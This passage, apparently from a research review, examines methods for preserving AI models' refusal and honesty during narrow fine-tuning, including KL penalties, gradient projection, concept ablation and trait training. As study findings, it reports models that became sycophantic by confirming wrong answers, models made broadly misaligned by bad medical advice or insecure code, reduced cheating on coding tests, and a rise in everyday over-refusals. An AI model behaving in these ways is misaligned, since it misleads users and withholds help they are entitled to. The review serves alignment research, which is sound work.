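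The number of weights that change is a poor guide to safety. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, which might explain why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the small share to bfloat16, a number format that stores a weight near 0.02 in steps of about 0.0001, so an update of 0.00001 is rounded away. With a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

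### Adding examples or penalising change

Another option is to give the model examples of the disposition during skill training. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of using a set of such examples less than a quarter the size of the task data.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to stop the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects. Here the task itself was harmful, so some conflict with alignment was unavoidable.

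Their other experiment is closer to narrow capability training. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model improved at mathematics but also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities, even when it could give the right one. The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting users who named the wrong capital.

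| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on the task and alignment examples together | Did not prevent misalignment unless the alignment examples had extra weight, which hurt the task |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes in output probabilities on the alignment examples | Among the best on medical advice, promising on false confirmation |
| Representation constraint | Penalises changes in activations on those examples | Promising on false confirmation |
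| Gradient projection | Removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient | Best trade-off on false confirmation |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | Among the best on medical advice |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the weight change onto the difference between aligned and base weights | Weak in both |
| O-LoRA | Keeps the task and alignment updates in perpendicular subspaces | Poor |

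The results on false confirmation varied widely across six training seeds, so the ranking there is uncertain. The failure of simple mixing is better supported, and the gradients suggest a reason for it. Let π be the model's current token probabilities and π₀ the original ones. When a mixed-in example has y as its next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores is

π − e_y,

where e_y is 1 for token y and 0 for every other token. With a penalty on KL(π₀‖π), the gradient is

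π − π₀.

The penalty's gradient is zero at the start of training, so the penalty has no effect until the model begins to change. Mixing in examples trains the model from the first step to reproduce their exact wording, which it can learn without keeping the broader disposition.

If the original model writes the examples, y is sampled from π₀ and the two gradients are the same on average. When a reader of *Selective Generalization* raised a similar point, Azarbal and colleagues replied that the model had not written the alignment answers and that some of those answers were not very aligned. Their test may therefore show a weakness of those examples more than a weakness of mixing. A more varied set of safety examples worked better. For refusal, a natural next test is to mix in the original model's answers to harmful prompts, along with its answers to harmless ones so that the model being trained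 doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The subject of the alignment examples matters too. Examples about greatest common divisors prevented false confirmation on that subject, but examples about capital cities did not. Similarly, training on a few refusals of malware requests may do little to keep the model refusing requests for help with fraud.

For the same reason, the effect of a KL penalty depends on which prompts it is computed on. Reinforcement learning usually applies it to prompts from the current task, and a penalty on mathematics problems doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to a request for malware. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty on the new prompts prevents forgetting only if they are close enough to the old ones, whereas a small divergence on the old prompts does limit forgetting. This may be another reason why KL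 regularisation did so little to preserve refusal in *Objective Matters*, where the penalty appears to have covered only the training prompts.

It is less clear how many examples a developer needs. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model whose outputs fall into an old group and a new one. If old samples make up a share λ of the SFT data, the best solution gives the old group a probability of exactly λ. Applied directly to refusal, this result implies that data with 10% refusals would preserve little refusal. But a small share could be enough, because a language model can respond differently to a harmful request and an arithmetic problem. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with as few as 10 examples after training.

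### Constraining activations during training

Some methods act on the model's activations instead of its answers. The Safety-Direction Penalty does this to preserve refusal, but in one model its apparent success came largely from answers stuck in repetitive loops.

Concept ablation fine-tuning stops training from using chosen concepts. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first looked for directions that represent unwanted concepts, such as crime or secrecy. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, the method replaces each activation h during training with

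h − VVᵀh.

The ablation also removes those directions from the gradients that pass through the layer, so the model has to learn the task some other way. After training, the model runs without ablation.

The researchers trained two models to write insecure code. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen model and 6-fold in a Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code. At the same level of coding performance, the models were also much less misaligned than ones trained on fewer examples, so the method does more than slow learning. Ablating random directions reduced misalignment less.

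Here too, a model learned the task with much less of the side effect, but the training data were flawed. For mathematics data, it isn't obvious what to ablate, because nobody has shown that learning mathematics relies on a concept that weakens refusal. A direction for complying with requests is one candidate, but removing it could interfere with learning to answer at all. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to bypass the ablated directions or otherwise generalise badly. Finding the right directions takes a lot of manual work.

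Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, applied a penalty to guard models, which screen the prompts sent to other models. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. The penalty compares the tuned model's activations h with the original ones h₀ on 80 safety prompts:

Σ ‖F ⊙ Uᵀ(h − h₀)‖².

The sum runs over several layers, U contains directions chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and F gives each direction a weight. The penalty grows when the task and safety gradients conflict. Hossain and colleagues describe F as an estimate of Fisher information, but they calculate it from squared activations, without gradients. F therefore measures how active a direction is, which may differ from how strongly that direction affects the output.

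Their most dramatic result is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning lowered Granite Guardian's refusal rate from 85% to 0%, and the penalty brought it back to 75%. The rates come from keyword matching on only 20 prompts. Without the penalty, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts became identical and every answer was ambiguous, so the model seems to have broken more generally rather than lost only its safety. Refusal is also an odd measure for a guard model, whose job is to classify prompts. LlamaGuard refused 5% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards.

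WildGuard, another guard model, was evaluated on four benchmarks with a separate judge. Its attack success rate was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Yet the penalty barely reduced the movement it was meant to limit, from 17.21 to 17.17 in the last layer, so it is unclear why refusal improved. Hossain and colleagues give no scores for the new task, so their results do not rule out the possibility that the method preserved refusal by preventing the model from learning the skill.

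### Strengthening dispositions before skill training

The remaining option is to make the disposition harder to lose. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across 12 subjects. These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

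The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. The reward seems to have caused the gain, because training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating on coding tests, so the effect spread well beyond health.

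Trait training did not weaken the model's skills. The model scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the model without trait training, and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4%. This is further evidence against the idea that skills and dispositions compete for scarce capacity. The model did become slightly less helpful, since refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

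The dispositions also seemed to last longer. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice and did the same to a version from before reinforcement learning. On a general test of misalignment, the earlier version's score fell by 0.36 and the trait-trained model's fell by 0.08. But the earlier version had received no reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might give similar protection. The fine-tuning data were also harmful, and resistance to bad advice might not carry over to fine-tuning on arithmetic.

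Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) took a different approach, teaching models the reasons for good behaviour. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, training on documents explaining those reasons improved alignment on new tests more than training only on examples of the behaviour, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

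Anthropic's interpretability team has since been less optimistic. In December 2026, it wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts could both be true if training on explanations and varied situations generalizes further than training on examples of one behaviour. Guo and colleagues' results fit this reading, since their extra refusal training produced a perfect score on HEx-PHI that did not last.

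A strong score before skill training is therefore poor evidence that a disposition will last. A direct test would train OpenAI's trait-trained model and the model given an equal amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data, then compare their dispositions at equal mathematical accuracy. The trait training would have made the dispositions more durable if they weakened less in the trait-trained model, but would only have raised their starting point if they weakened equally in both.
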